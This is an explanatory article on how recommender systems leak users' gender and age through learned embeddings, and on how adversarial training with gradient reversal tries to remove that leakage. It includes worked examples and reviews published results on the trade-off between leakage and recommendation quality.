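# Removing protected attributes from recommender models, and what happens to the text they generate

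## How does a recommender learn a user's gender without being told, and why remove it?

A recommender system is software that picks the films, songs, products or jobs a particular user is likely to want. Most recommenders learn from past behaviour, and what they learn often reveals things the user never disclosed, such as gender or age. Researchers call these protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics that should not affect how the system treats someone. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to remove them from recommender models, most often by gradient reversal, a training method that makes the attributes harder to infer from the numbers the model uses to represent a user. Language models now also write recommendations and explain them, and that text might still reflect an attribute that engineers have removed from those numbers.

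### From viewing habits to user embeddings

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides recommenders into two broad families. Content filtering uses descriptions, such as a film's genre and cast or a user's answers to a questionnaire. Collaborative filtering relies only on past behaviour, on the principle that people who agreed about many films will probably agree about the next one.

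Matrix factorization is a standard way to do this. It gives each user u a list of numbers, the vector p_u, and each item i a vector q_i of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Training looks for the vectors that make this sum as small as possible over all known ratings r_ui:

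Σ (r_ui − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²)

The squared difference penalises wrong predictions. The λ term penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from memorising the ratings it has already seen. The vector p_u is the user embedding, and the formula has no term for gender.

A toy case with one number per user and per film shows how a recommender can learn a user's gender without being told. Below, +1 means the user liked the film, −1 means they disliked it, and a dash means they haven't seen it. Suppose training has so far given the two period dramas the value +1 and the two war films −1. Without the λ term, the best value for each user is then the average of rating times film value over the films that user rated.

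| User | Gender (hidden from the model) | Drama A | Drama B | War film C | War film D | User embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | +1 | +1 | −1 | – | +1 |
| Bea | woman | +1 | – | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Carla | woman | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Dan | man | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | −1 |
| Emil | man | – | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Finn | man | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |

Ana's predicted rating for war film D is (+1) × (−1) = −1, so the system will not suggest it. The embedding also reveals gender, since guessing "woman" for a positive number and "man" for a negative one is right for five of the six users. This works because the number represents taste, and taste is correlated with gender in this population. The guess is wrong for Carla, who likes war films and therefore gets the same number as Finn.

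Koren and colleagues found something close to this axis in real data. They factorized film ratings from about 500,000 anonymous Netflix customers. The most important dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror "aimed at a male or adolescent audience" at one end, and serious drama and comedy with strong female leads at the other.

Many newer models compute each user's embedding instead of storing it. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) tries to remove protected attributes from one such model, MultVAE. In MultVAE, a neural network called the encoder compresses a user's whole history, represented as a row of ones and zeros, into a short vector. A second network, the decoder, expands that vector into scores for every item. Gender can enter the vector through the same correlation.

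### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the degree to which someone can predict a protected attribute from a vector, a recommended list or a text. To measure it in a vector, researchers freeze the trained recommender, then train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict gender from the embeddings of users whose gender they know, and test it on other users. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) found that such a classifier correctly predicted the gender of up to 77.8% of users, although the recommender never had access to gender. Later architectures also leak. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), a study of item vectors, cites leaks from graph-based and transferred user embeddings as the motive for recent defences.

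A figure like 77.8% is easy to over-read. In that dataset 71.7% of users are men, so a program that ignores the embedding and always answers "man" already scores 71.7%. Balanced accuracy removes this free credit. It takes the attacker's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women separately and averages the two, so that with two groups chance is always 0.5. Take 100 users, 72 of them men:

| Attacker | Men right (of 72) | Women right (of 28) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
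|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "man" | 72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Uses the embedding | 50 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Plain accuracy makes the attacker that has learned something look slightly worse than the one that has learned nothing. This happened in practice on the same film data, where the attacker that Ganhör and colleagues trained against MultVAE had a plain accuracy of 0.692, below that of the constant guess, and a balanced accuracy of 0.707.

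The same caution applies to recommended lists. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) inferred users' personal characteristics from the items a system had recommended, and reported headline accuracies of 0.764 and 0.6477. The lists seem to leak these characteristics, but we can't tell how much without the share of the largest group to compare with each accuracy.

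Resheff and colleagues offer a proof that a good recommender must leak a protected attribute under a certain condition. Here v is the user's true reaction to an item, v̂ is the prediction and d is the protected attribute. If v̂ carries more information about v than the uncertainty about v that remains once d is known, then v̂ must also carry information about d. The user embedding carries at least as much information about d, because the prediction depends only on the embedding when the item vectors are fixed. They conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic, but the theorem only covers cases that meet the condition.

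Suppose half the users are women, and three quarters of women like a certain drama but only a quarter of men do. Uncertainty about a random user's reaction is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, and knowing the user's gender lowers it only to 0.81 bits. The theorem applies only to predictions that supply more than 0.81 bits of information about the reaction. If errors fall evenly on likes and dislikes, a recommender must be right about 97% of the time to supply that much. Few recommenders come near that accuracy, so for ordinary systems leakage has to be measured. The measurement is a lower bound, since a stronger attacker may detect leakage that a weaker one misses.

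### The datasets and their labels

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) holds about a million ratings of 4,000 films by some 6,000 users, who supplied their own gender, age band and occupation. Nobody checked their answers. *LFM-2b* (Schedl, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) covers just over two billion plays by 120,322 users of the music platform Last.fm between February 2005 and March 2020, but includes demographic details for only some of the users. Studies of gender use subsets of this data. Ganhör and colleagues used one with 19,972 users, 77.9% of them men, and a random sample of the tracks.

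MovieLens-1M is dated, because it records the tastes of people who rated films before 2003, when streaming had not yet changed what people watch. LFM-2b can no longer be downloaded from Johannes Kepler University's *LFM-2b Dataset* page because of licence issues, so outsiders will find it hard to repeat the music experiments.

The gender labels are less detailed than the behavioural data they accompany. MovieLens-1M allows only male and female. LFM-2b also has a "neutral" value, but men and women account for every user in the slice just mentioned. Binary labels are normal in the field. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021. Of the 73 that used a gender variable, 62 treated it as binary without comment, and none had a category that affirmed a non-binary identity. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 on such data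 therefore means that an attacker cannot tell men from women, but it doesn't show whether the embedding singles out people who are neither.

### What a good list looks like

Removing information from an embedding may make the recommendations worse, so studies report their quality alongside leakage. To measure quality, they usually hide some of the items a user chose, have the model rank the catalogue, and see how high the hidden items come. Ganhör and colleagues hide 20% of each test user's history and look at the top ten places.

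Suppose a user has three hidden films, and the top five places of the list look like this:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden film? | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Weight of the place | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Recall is the share of the hidden films that the list recovers, regardless of order. Here it is 2 of 3, or 0.67. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more weight to hits nearer the top. A hit at place i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), the weight shown in the table. This list scores 1.00 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would put all three films at the top and score 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so the NDCG is 1.43 / 2.13 = 0.67. If the two hits moved to places 4 and 5, recall would stay at 0.67 but NDCG would fall to 0.38.

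### Why remove the attribute: three aims

The simplest remedy is never to give the model the attribute, which the fairness literature calls fairness through unawareness. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, note that researchers widely dismiss this approach because other data carry the same biases. The toy model above was never given gender, yet its embedding leaked it. That leak is a fact about a vector, and whether it is objectionable is a separate question. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, using "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the moral judgement of it. Pinney and colleagues advise against personalising by gender because that relies on stereotypes. They favour personalising by a user's own behaviour, but that is how the embedding came to reflect gender.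 The case for removal therefore needs a more definite aim, and papers tend to conflate three.

One reason to remove the attribute is privacy, so that nobody can infer it. The recommender's own operator may be the one trying to do so. In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) designed a system that uses ratings from users who disclose their gender to learn which films men and women rate most differently. It then asks new users to rate those films, pretending that this is to improve the service. With only ten questions, it classified users 3 to 20% more accurately than rival methods, without making its recommendations worse.

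Another aim is a neutral representation, meaning that the vector does not encode the attribute. The last is fair output, meaning that lists or texts should not differ unjustly between groups. Resheff and colleagues say their method serves both privacy and fairness because information scrubbed from the vector "can't enter into the decision making". The aims overlap, but a system can meet one and miss another. Suppose that in the earlier population, where half the users are women, each user likes exactly one of two films. Three quarters of the women like the drama, and three quarters of the men like the war film.

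- **Private, but not neutral.** A company keeps its embeddings on a secure server and shows each list only to its owner. Outsiders learn nothing, and the vectors still encode gender. Against an operator like the one Bhagat and colleagues imagined, this is no protection.
- **Neutral, but not private.** Engineers clean every embedding and leave the rating histories in a database. Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, had already shown that ratings alone reveal gender with high accuracy, given a fairly small number of users who disclose theirs.
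- **Neutral, but not fair.** With nothing left to tell users apart, the system recommends the war film to everyone. That satisfies statistical parity, under which each group must have the same chance of receiving a given recommendation. Yet 75% of men get the film they like and only 25% of women do. This fails equal opportunity, under which the items people want must reach each group at the same rate.
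- **Fair, but not neutral.** A system that gives everyone the film they like satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. Its lists now differ by gender, and so do the embeddings behind them, so it fails statistical parity.

The right standard depends on what the system recommends. If men and women are recommended different films, that may reflect harmless differences in taste. But Vassøy and Langseth give the example of job recommendations, which can steer women towards lower-paid work because women earned less in the historical data.

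### Two ways into text

In an older recommender the output is a ranked list. Text comes in by two routes, and the attribute travels differently along each.

In one design, a conventional recommender still makes the user embedding, and a language model, the generator, writes text for the user, such as a sentence on why a film suits them. A language model turns each word of its input into a vector before processing it. Designers can put the user embedding at the start of that sequence, resized if necessary, followed by the item's vector. Every word the generator then produces can depend on both vectors. If the user embedding carries gender, the wording may vary with gender even though no gendered word entered the system. Removing gender from the embedding closes this particular channel, if the removal works.

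In the other route, the language model is itself the recommender. This LLM recommender reads a prompt listing what the user has watched and replies with titles (some versions also take user tokens). *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compares two prompts for four such models, one with only the viewing history and one that adds three sensitive attributes. Leaving the attributes out is again unawareness, and the prompt may still reveal them. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) point out in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* that language models can infer gender from names and pronouns.

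Researchers can change a single fact in a prompt and keep everything else the same. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) uses counterfactual pairs, two prompts with the same viewing profile, one containing "The user is a woman" and the other "The user is a man". For each pair it records both the recommended lists and the model's internal representations. Any difference between the two lists comes from the stated gender, since nothing else changed. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, warn that such a difference is not necessarily unfair, because it may reflect legitimate preferences. For that reason, some newer tests measure whether the change leaves one group with less useful recommendations.

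## How does adversarial training remove an attribute from a user embedding?

When a text generator uses a user embedding from a conventional recommender, engineers can try to remove the protected attribute from the embedding before any text is generated. The usual method, adversarial training, adds a second model, the adversary, which predicts the attribute from the embedding. The two models train at the same time. The adversary learns to predict the attribute more accurately, while the recommender learns to produce embeddings that still give good recommendations but cause the adversary to predict the attribute incorrectly. After training, engineers discard the adversary.

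### The min-max objective

Let θ stand for every number that training can adjust in the recommender, including the user embeddings, and ω for the adversary's weights. L_rec is the recommendation loss, which is low when the recommender predicts well. L_adv is the adversary's loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the adversary gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.99 for the correct answer costs 0.01, a coin toss costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The objective combines the two losses:

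min over θ, max over ω: L_rec(θ) − λ · L_adv(θ, ω)

The adversary's weights, ω, affect only L_adv. Because L_adv has a minus sign, maximizing the whole expression over ω minimizes L_adv, so the inner problem is to train a good classifier. The outer problem is to find embeddings that keep L_rec low and L_adv high, with λ setting the relative weight of the two losses.

*Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) gives three conditions under which, in theory, the embedding ends up with no information about a two-valued attribute. Both models must be flexible enough, the adversary must be optimal after every change to the recommender, and λ must grow without limit. Real training runs don't meet the last two conditions. With an unlimited λ, L_rec also stops mattering, so a recommender that gives every user the same vector satisfies the objective perfectly.

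### One training step

Training a model involves computing the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number, and changing each number slightly to reduce the loss. Gradient reversal instead changes the user embedding to increase the adversary's loss.

Suppose a user's embedding is z = (0.5, 1) and their true label is 1, which here means "woman". The adversary is linear with weights (2, 0), so it uses only the first number in the embedding. The step size is 0.1 and λ is 1.

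1. The adversary's score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a confidence of 0.731 that the user is a woman.
2. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to z is (confidence − label) × weights. Here that is (0.731 − 1) × (2, 0) = (−0.538, 0).
3. An ordinary step goes against the gradient. It would raise z₁ from 0.5 to 0.554 and make the user's gender easier to predict.
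4. The reversed step goes with the gradient and lowers z₁ to about 0.446. The score falls to 0.892 and the confidence to about 0.709. The second number stays at 1, because the adversary gives it no weight.

The adversary updates its weights in the same step, but its gradient is not reversed. That gradient is (confidence − label) × z, or (−0.134, −0.269), so its weights move to (2.013, 0.027). After both updates, its confidence is 0.716, and it has begun to use the embedding's second number. A single step therefore achieves little, and over many thousands of steps, training has to remove gender from every part of the embedding where the adversary can detect it.

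In practice, programmers insert a gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the adversary. On the way forward, this layer passes the numbers through unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary sits above the layer and receives the normal gradient, while the embedding below receives the reversed one, so a single backward pass trains both. The device comes from domain-adversarial training, whose aim was a representation that doesn't reveal which dataset an example came from. Resheff and colleagues brought it to recommenders in 2018, as far as they knew for the first time. Their update for a user vector p_u, with step size α, is

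p_u ← p_u − α (∂L_rec/∂p_u − λ · ∂L_adv/∂p_u)

Other teams train the two models in turn, holding one fixed while they update the other. The objective is the same.

### What λ does

Removal is difficult because the number that reveals gender usually also carries taste. Suppose that in the example the recommendation loss on its own would raise z₁ by 0.040. The outcome of one step then depends on λ:

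| λ | Push from the recommendation loss | Push from the reversed gradient | New z₁ | Adversary's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.040 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.746 |
| 0.5 | +0.040 | −0.027 | 0.513 | 0.736 |
| 1 | +0.040 | −0.054 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 10 | +0.040 | −0.538 | 0.002 | 0.501 |

The last column keeps the adversary's weights at their starting values. With λ = 0.5, the user's gender becomes slightly easier to predict than at the start, because the training step changes the embedding more to predict taste than to hide gender. With λ = 10, a single step reduces the first number almost to zero, which also removes almost all the information the recommender could get from it about the user's taste.

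Resheff and colleagues note that the method reduces to ordinary training when λ is 0, and that when λ is negative, the recommender and the adversary cooperate, so the embedding reveals more about the attribute. A sign error is enough to cause this. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has the correct minus sign in its equation but a plus sign in its pseudocode, so a programmer who copied the pseudocode literally would train the system to keep the attribute.

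Values of λ are hard to compare across systems because the two losses can have very different scales. Resheff and colleagues got their best compromise at 0.1, and Bose and Hamilton used 1,000. Li and colleagues chose values from 10 to 50 for films and from 100 to 1,000 for insurance products. Researchers have to find the value by trial and error for each dataset, which requires attribute labels.

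### Where to attach the adversary

The simplest place to remove an attribute is the user vector. Resheff and colleagues trained a matrix factorization model on MovieLens-1M to rank films a user had watched above films they hadn't. They attached two linear adversaries to the user vectors, one for gender and one for seven age groups. With vectors of ten numbers and λ = 1, they tried to predict gender from the finished vectors with eight classifiers, and none beat the constant guess "man" by more than 0.1 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured plain accuracy instead of balanced accuracy.

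A proof in the same paper shows that if a user vector contains no information about gender, neither do the scores that depend on it alone. The rating history in the database still reveals gender. The recommended list may also reveal it, since recommenders usually leave out items the user already knows. For example, if a woman has seen every period drama in the catalogue, none will appear on her list, and their absence is a clue to her gender.

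Bose and Hamilton place a filter between the user vector and the rest of the system. The filter is a small neural network that turns one vector into another of the same length, and the adversary receives only the filtered version. They start from the idea of a button that says "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". Only some users will press it, so the system needs filters that it can switch on and off. Li and colleagues develop this into a scheme in which each user chooses which attributes to hide, such as gender or age.

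The original vector stays in the system with the attribute still in it. A filter can therefore hide the attribute from anything that uses only the filtered vector, but not from someone who gains access to the stored originals. A company also cannot simply add these particular filters to a recommender it has already trained, because in both papers the filters and the embeddings are trained together.

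Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, start from finished embeddings, which can come from any recommender. Their system, FairGo, filters both the user and item vectors. It also gives the adversary a second input, which summarises the user's neighbourhood in a graph that links each user to every item they have rated. In the basic version, this summary is the average of the rated items' vectors, weighted by the ratings.

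The toy case, with period dramas at +1 and war films at −1, shows how the attribute can come back through the films a user has rated. Suppose cleaning has set every user's own number to 0. If one user gives a drama five stars and a war film one star, the weighted average of the films' numbers is (5 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 6 = 0.67. A user with the opposite tastes gets −0.67.

Wu and colleagues found the same in real data. They measured leakage by AUC, the probability that an attacker's score for "woman" is higher for a random woman than for a random man, so 0.5 is again chance. In a graph-based recommender on MovieLens-1M, users' own vectors gave an AUC of 0.704, and the averages of their neighbours' vectors gave 0.680. Averages over neighbours two and three steps away gave 0.581 and 0.513. FairGo can hide the attribute in both the user vector and the neighbourhood summary, but not from an attacker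 who knows the titles of the films a user rated, because that attacker doesn't need FairGo's vectors.

*Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence against an outsider who sees both the items a user has rated and the new recommendations. The recommender itself is trusted. During training, an adversary runs the vectors of all these items through a recurrent neural network in sequence, then adds the user's own vector. After each update, the recommender produces new lists and the adversary trains on them. Picking the top items is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the adversary's reversed gradient can reach the recommender only through the item and user vectors.

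This system can choose recommendations that make a user's collection less typical of their gender, but it can't change what the user has already watched. Beigi and colleagues tested it on a MovieLens dataset in which the average user had rated 129 films. They removed 35 real films from each test user's history and added 35 recommended ones. Their outside attacker had learned from unaltered histories, so it couldn't adapt to the lists that the defence produces. The leakage they report for the unprotected system is the same whether they swap 35, 40 or 45 films, so it's unclear whether the unprotected system's users went through the same swap. If they didn't, part of the improvement comes from deleting real films.

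The table gives one gender result from each design.

| Work | Input to the adversary | Gender leakage, before and after | Recommendation quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resheff and colleagues | User vector | Accuracy 77.0% → 71.3% (constant guess 71.7%) | Hidden film in the top ten: 3.05% → 2.88% |
| Bose and Hamilton | Filtered user vector | AUC 0.712 → 0.511 | Rating error 0.865 → 1.01 |
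| Li and colleagues | Filtered user vector | AUC 0.787 → 0.535 | NDCG of the top five: 0.496 → 0.478 |
| Wu and colleagues | Filtered user vector and neighbourhood | AUC 0.704 → 0.504 | Rating error 0.856 → 0.907 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Item list and user vector | AUC 0.766 → 0.604 | Precision of the top 35: 0.156 → 0.152 |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the recommenders and attackers differ. The attacker in the FairGo test, for instance, was only a linear classifier, and a stronger one might have found more information about the attribute. Bose and Hamilton say that removing attributes increases error by roughly 10%, but the figures in the table, which come from removing three attributes together, give an increase of 17%.

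In the only direct comparison, Wu and colleagues ran Bose and Hamilton's method on their own data and got an AUC of 0.518 and a rating error of 0.920. FairGo, applied to a plain matrix factorization model, got an AUC of 0.504 and a rating error of 0.915. Adding the neighbourhood seems to help only slightly by this measure.

### Several attributes at once, and age

The obvious way to remove several attributes is to train one adversary for each and add up their losses. Resheff and colleagues did this for gender and age, and Beigi and colleagues for gender, age and occupation. AdvXMultVAE, a successor to Ganhör and colleagues' Adv-MultVAE, takes a similar approach. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) object in *LEGO* that such adversaries can pull an embedding in conflicting directions.

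Adding a second adversary to the worked example can make gender easier to predict. Suppose the woman with the embedding (0.5, 1) is also under 25, and the second adversary predicts "under 25" with weights (−2, 0). It gives her true age group a confidence of only 0.269. Its reversed gradient lowers that confidence further by raising z₁ by 0.146, while the gender adversary's reversed gradient lowers z₁ by 0.054. Together they raise z₁ from 0.5 to 0.592, which increases the gender adversary's confidence from 0.731 to 0.766.

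Results differ on whether joint training removes an attribute better than training against that attribute alone. When Beigi and colleagues trained against gender alone, the AUC for gender fell to 0.533, compared with 0.604 when they trained against all three attributes. But protecting gender alone left the AUC for age at 0.679, while joint training brought it down to 0.540. Bose and Hamilton found that joint training on MovieLens-1M removed slightly more gender information than a gender adversary alone, and they credited correlations between the attributes. Joint training removed less on Reddit data, where the "attributes" were whether a user had commented in each of ten communities.

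When users choose which attributes to hide, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three attributes give seven combinations, and ten give 1,023. Li and colleagues compare two methods. The first trains a filter for each combination. The second trains a filter for each attribute and averages the outputs of those the user has switched on. Combination filters usually removed more attribute information. In one matrix factorization model, the AUC for predicting gender was 0.535 with combination filters and 0.552 with averaged ones. Combination filters also tended to reduce recommendation accuracy less when a user hid a single attribute.

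Li and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. If gender must be unreadable in the average of the gender filter's and age filter's outputs, the age filter has to remove some gender information too. It also removes that information when a user hides only age, which makes the recommendations worse without any benefit.

Averaging is nevertheless the only practical option when there are many attributes. Bose and Hamilton train their filters on a random selection of attributes at each step, including each attribute with probability one half. To test whether the filters also work on new combinations of attributes, they held out a tenth of the combinations when training on Reddit. Leakage on the held-out combinations was only 0.025 higher.

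These systems treat age as a set of categories rather than a number. Beigi and colleagues use three bands (under 35, 35 to 45, and over 45), and studies of MovieLens-1M generally keep the dataset's seven bands. Training against an adversary that predicts bands does not push the embedding to remove age differences within a band. With a first band of "under 35", the embedding could still separate teenagers from 30-year-olds. Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the bands, so predicting a neighboring band can produce the same loss as predicting a distant one.

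Resheff and colleagues call the extension to continuous attributes trivial, though they don't test it. Presumably the adversary would predict age as a number, and training would reverse the gradient of its squared error. But the best prediction under squared error is the average age, which can be the same for groups with different ages. Suppose one region of the embedding space contains only 40-year-olds, while another contains equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds. The best prediction is 40 in both, so the adversary provides no gradient to remove the difference between them, and a user's region still reveals whether they are 40.

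### Why training is unstable

Ordinary training minimizes a fixed loss function, but in adversarial training, each model's updates change the loss function that the other is minimizing. As a result, there is no single loss that should keep falling, and the two models can cycle without converging.

Cross-entropy makes this worse because its gradient is largest for embeddings that already mislead the adversary. In the worked example, the slope of the adversary's loss along z₁ is twice the gap between 1 and its confidence in the correct answer. When that confidence is 0.99, the slope is only 0.02, so the embedding barely moves even though it reveals the attribute. When the confidence is 0.01, the slope is 1.98.

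A reversed step that is too large can leave the attribute in the embeddings. If we add a man at (−0.5, 1) to the example, set λ to 20 and leave out the recommendation loss, one reversed step moves the woman's first coordinate from 0.5 to −0.576 and the man's from −0.5 to 0.576. The adversary now misclassifies both, but only because they have swapped sides, and they are further apart than before. A new classifier with weights (−2, 0) identifies each correctly with a confidence of 0.760, up from 0.731 before the step.

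Something like this may explain an odd result from Resheff and colleagues. With vectors of 50 numbers and λ = 1, the share of users whose gender their classifier predicted correctly rose from 77.8% without an adversary to 86.0% with one. For age group, it rose from 44.9% to 70.3%. They suspect that the learning rate was too high and the system diverged. Beigi and colleagues saw a milder version, in which leakage fell as they raised the adversary's weight to 0.5 and then rose again at higher weights, while the recommendations kept getting worse.

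Removal also depends on how well the adversary predicts the attribute. If it has learned little, its gradient points in a roughly arbitrary direction, and reversing that gradient damages the embedding without hiding the attribute. Bose and Hamilton update the adversary five times for every update of the recommender, and Li and colleagues ten times, to keep it close to the optimum that the theory requires. Extra updates can't make up for a shortage of examples, though. Wu and colleagues got erratic results for occupation, and they guess that 6,040 users spread unevenly over 21 occupations are too few to train an adversary well.

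### Which designs are still in use

The designs above date from 2018 to 2021 and are best read as the origin of the method, but their core was still in use in late 2025. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same min-max objective and gradient reversal layer to federated recommenders, in which each user's history stays on their own device and a server combines the model updates. Earlier systems could stabilize the process by training the adversary for a while before switching on the reversal, but this works poorly when only a random tenth of the devices takes part in each round.

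Their remedy is for a device to apply the reversed gradient only when the adversary predicts its user's attribute correctly. This prevents the harm in the example of the young woman, where reversing the gradient of an adversary that was already wrong about her age made her gender easier to predict. On MovieLens-1M, the rule gave better recommendations than reversing at every step, with about the same leakage. A third method, training the adversary in advance, left the most leakage.

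The results depended heavily on the underlying recommender. In one model, balanced accuracy for gender fell from 0.703 to 0.514, but NDCG also fell, from 0.390 to 0.352. In another, which stores a table of numbers for each user instead of one short vector, balanced accuracy fell only from 0.709 to 0.628.

The federated setting also creates a new leak, because each device has to train the adversary on its owner's true gender, and traces of that label remain in the gradients it sends to the server. In a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, an attack on those gradients recovered gender with up to 90% accuracy. Adding random noise inside the adversary lowered this to 58% in the same model.

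Later work also uses filters, in altered forms. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Fairness for Cold-Start Recommendation*, train a filter and an adversary on established users, then transfer the result to newcomers with few or no ratings. Yu and colleagues still clean an embedding separately for each attribute and combine the results, but they replace the adversary with a direct estimate of how much information about the attribute remains. One reason is that with one adversary per attribute, engineers must retrain whenever the set of protected attributes changes, whereas separately cleaned embeddings need only new weights for the combination.

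Neither of the two 2025 systems extends the adversary to the neighbourhood or the recommended list. In 2026, *Encoded but Exposed* mentions attribute unlearning and defences during training as recent responses to leaking user embeddings, but doesn't say which of these rely on an adversary.

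## What does removal cost, and what does it buy?

The adversarial systems built between 2018 and 2021 all made recommendations worse when they removed gender, by roughly 3% to 17% depending on the system and the measure. Some of that decline can come from losing information the recommender could have used, and some may come from the training procedure damaging the model in ways unrelated to gender. A 2022 experiment partly separates these two effects.

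### Adv-MultVAE

Ganhör and colleagues started from MultVAE, the model that computes each user's embedding from their history. For each number in the embedding, the encoder outputs an average and a spread, and during training the model draws the number at random from the bell curve with that average and spread. The training loss rises when the model reconstructs the history poorly and when these bell curves stray too far from a standard one.

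Adv-MultVAE adds a gender adversary and a gradient reversal layer. Unlike a system that uses a filter, it doesn't keep an uncleaned copy of the embedding, because the reversed gradient changes the encoder itself.

The team tested it on MovieLens-1M and LFM2B-DB, the subset of LFM-2b described earlier. After filtering, the data covered 3,416 films and 99,639 tracks. The team recorded a film as a one if the user had rated it at all, and a track as a one if the user had played it at least twice. They divided the users into five groups, trained on three, tuned the settings on the fourth and tested on the fifth, then rotated the groups. Test users were therefore always new to the encoder. In the training groups, they duplicated the records of randomly chosen women until there were as many women as men. Afterwards they measured leakage by training an attacker on the frozen model's embeddings.

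| Data | Model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | MultVAE, best epoch | 0.707 | 0.621 | 0.596 |
| MovieLens-1M | MultVAE, last epoch | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.566 |
| MovieLens-1M | Adv-MultVAE | 0.572 | 0.593 | 0.569 |
| LFM2B-DB | MultVAE, best epoch | 0.717 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| LFM2B-DB | MultVAE, last epoch | 0.717 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| LFM2B-DB | Adv-MultVAE | 0.609 | 0.206 | 0.189 |

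Compared with MultVAE at its best, Adv-MultVAE removed about 65% of the attacker's advantage over chance on films and half of it on music. NDCG fell by 4.5% on films and 2.4% on music, and both drops are statistically significant.

Ganhör and colleagues chose the two models' epochs (full passes through the training data) by different criteria, however, so the comparison isn't like for like. For MultVAE, they kept the epoch with the highest NDCG on the validation users. For Adv-MultVAE, they kept the epoch at which the adversary's balanced accuracy was lowest, usually one of the last. Both models recommend best early in training, then get slightly worse as they overfit, learning quirks of the training users that don't apply to anyone else. Leakage falls considerably only in later epochs. Choosing by leakage therefore picks a model that has trained for too long to recommend at its best, whether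 or not removing the protected attribute also removed useful information.

At the last epoch, MultVAE, which has no adversary, had an NDCG of 0.591 on films and 0.206 on music, and Adv-MultVAE did not differ significantly from it on either dataset. By this comparison, the apparent loss in accuracy from adding the adversary is due entirely to the choice of epoch.

A company would still lose 4.5% of its NDCG on films, because without an adversary it would deploy the best epoch. The loss might be avoidable if leakage could fall before overfitting sets in. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is. An adversary disturbs training, which can slow overfitting, so Adv-MultVAE may have lost some accuracy by discarding useful information and gained about as much by overfitting less. A cleaner test would compare the best NDCG that each model reaches at each level of leakage.

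### Removing gender and age together

In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) built AdvXMultVAE by attaching a second adversary to the same model. This adversary predicts age as a number instead of a band. They tried six values of λ for each attribute, including zero, which gives 36 combinations. The music data this time were a smaller sample of 8,663 users.

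The table shows the setting with the least leakage for each choice of adversaries. With both adversaries, this means the least gender leakage. Age error is the attacker's average error in years, converted from the paper's percentages.

| Adversaries | Films: NDCG | Films: gender balanced accuracy | Films: age error | Music: NDCG | Music: gender balanced accuracy | Music: age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
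| None | 0.627 | 0.698 | 8.7 | 0.475 | 0.670 | 5.1 |
| Gender | 0.612 | 0.591 | 8.7 | 0.465 | 0.530 | 5.2 |
| Age | 0.625 | 0.693 | 10.3 | 0.474 | 0.680 | 5.2 |
| Both | 0.612 | 0.571 | 10.1 | 0.459 | 0.528 | 5.2 |

Removing both attributes lowered NDCG by 2.4% on films and 3.3% on music. Removing age alone lowered it by only 0.3% on films and 0.1% on music, but on music there was little age information to remove, since the attacker's error hardly changed. On films, removing both attributes lowered NDCG no more than removing gender alone.

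Joint removal also seems to hide gender better than a gender adversary alone, with a balanced accuracy of 0.571 against 0.591 on films, but the evidence is weak. The joint removal figure is the best of 25 settings, compared with five for the gender adversary, so joint removal had more chances to get a low number by luck. Balanced accuracy also varied by more than five percentage points between groups of test users, and Escobedo and colleagues did not find the difference in gender leakage significant.

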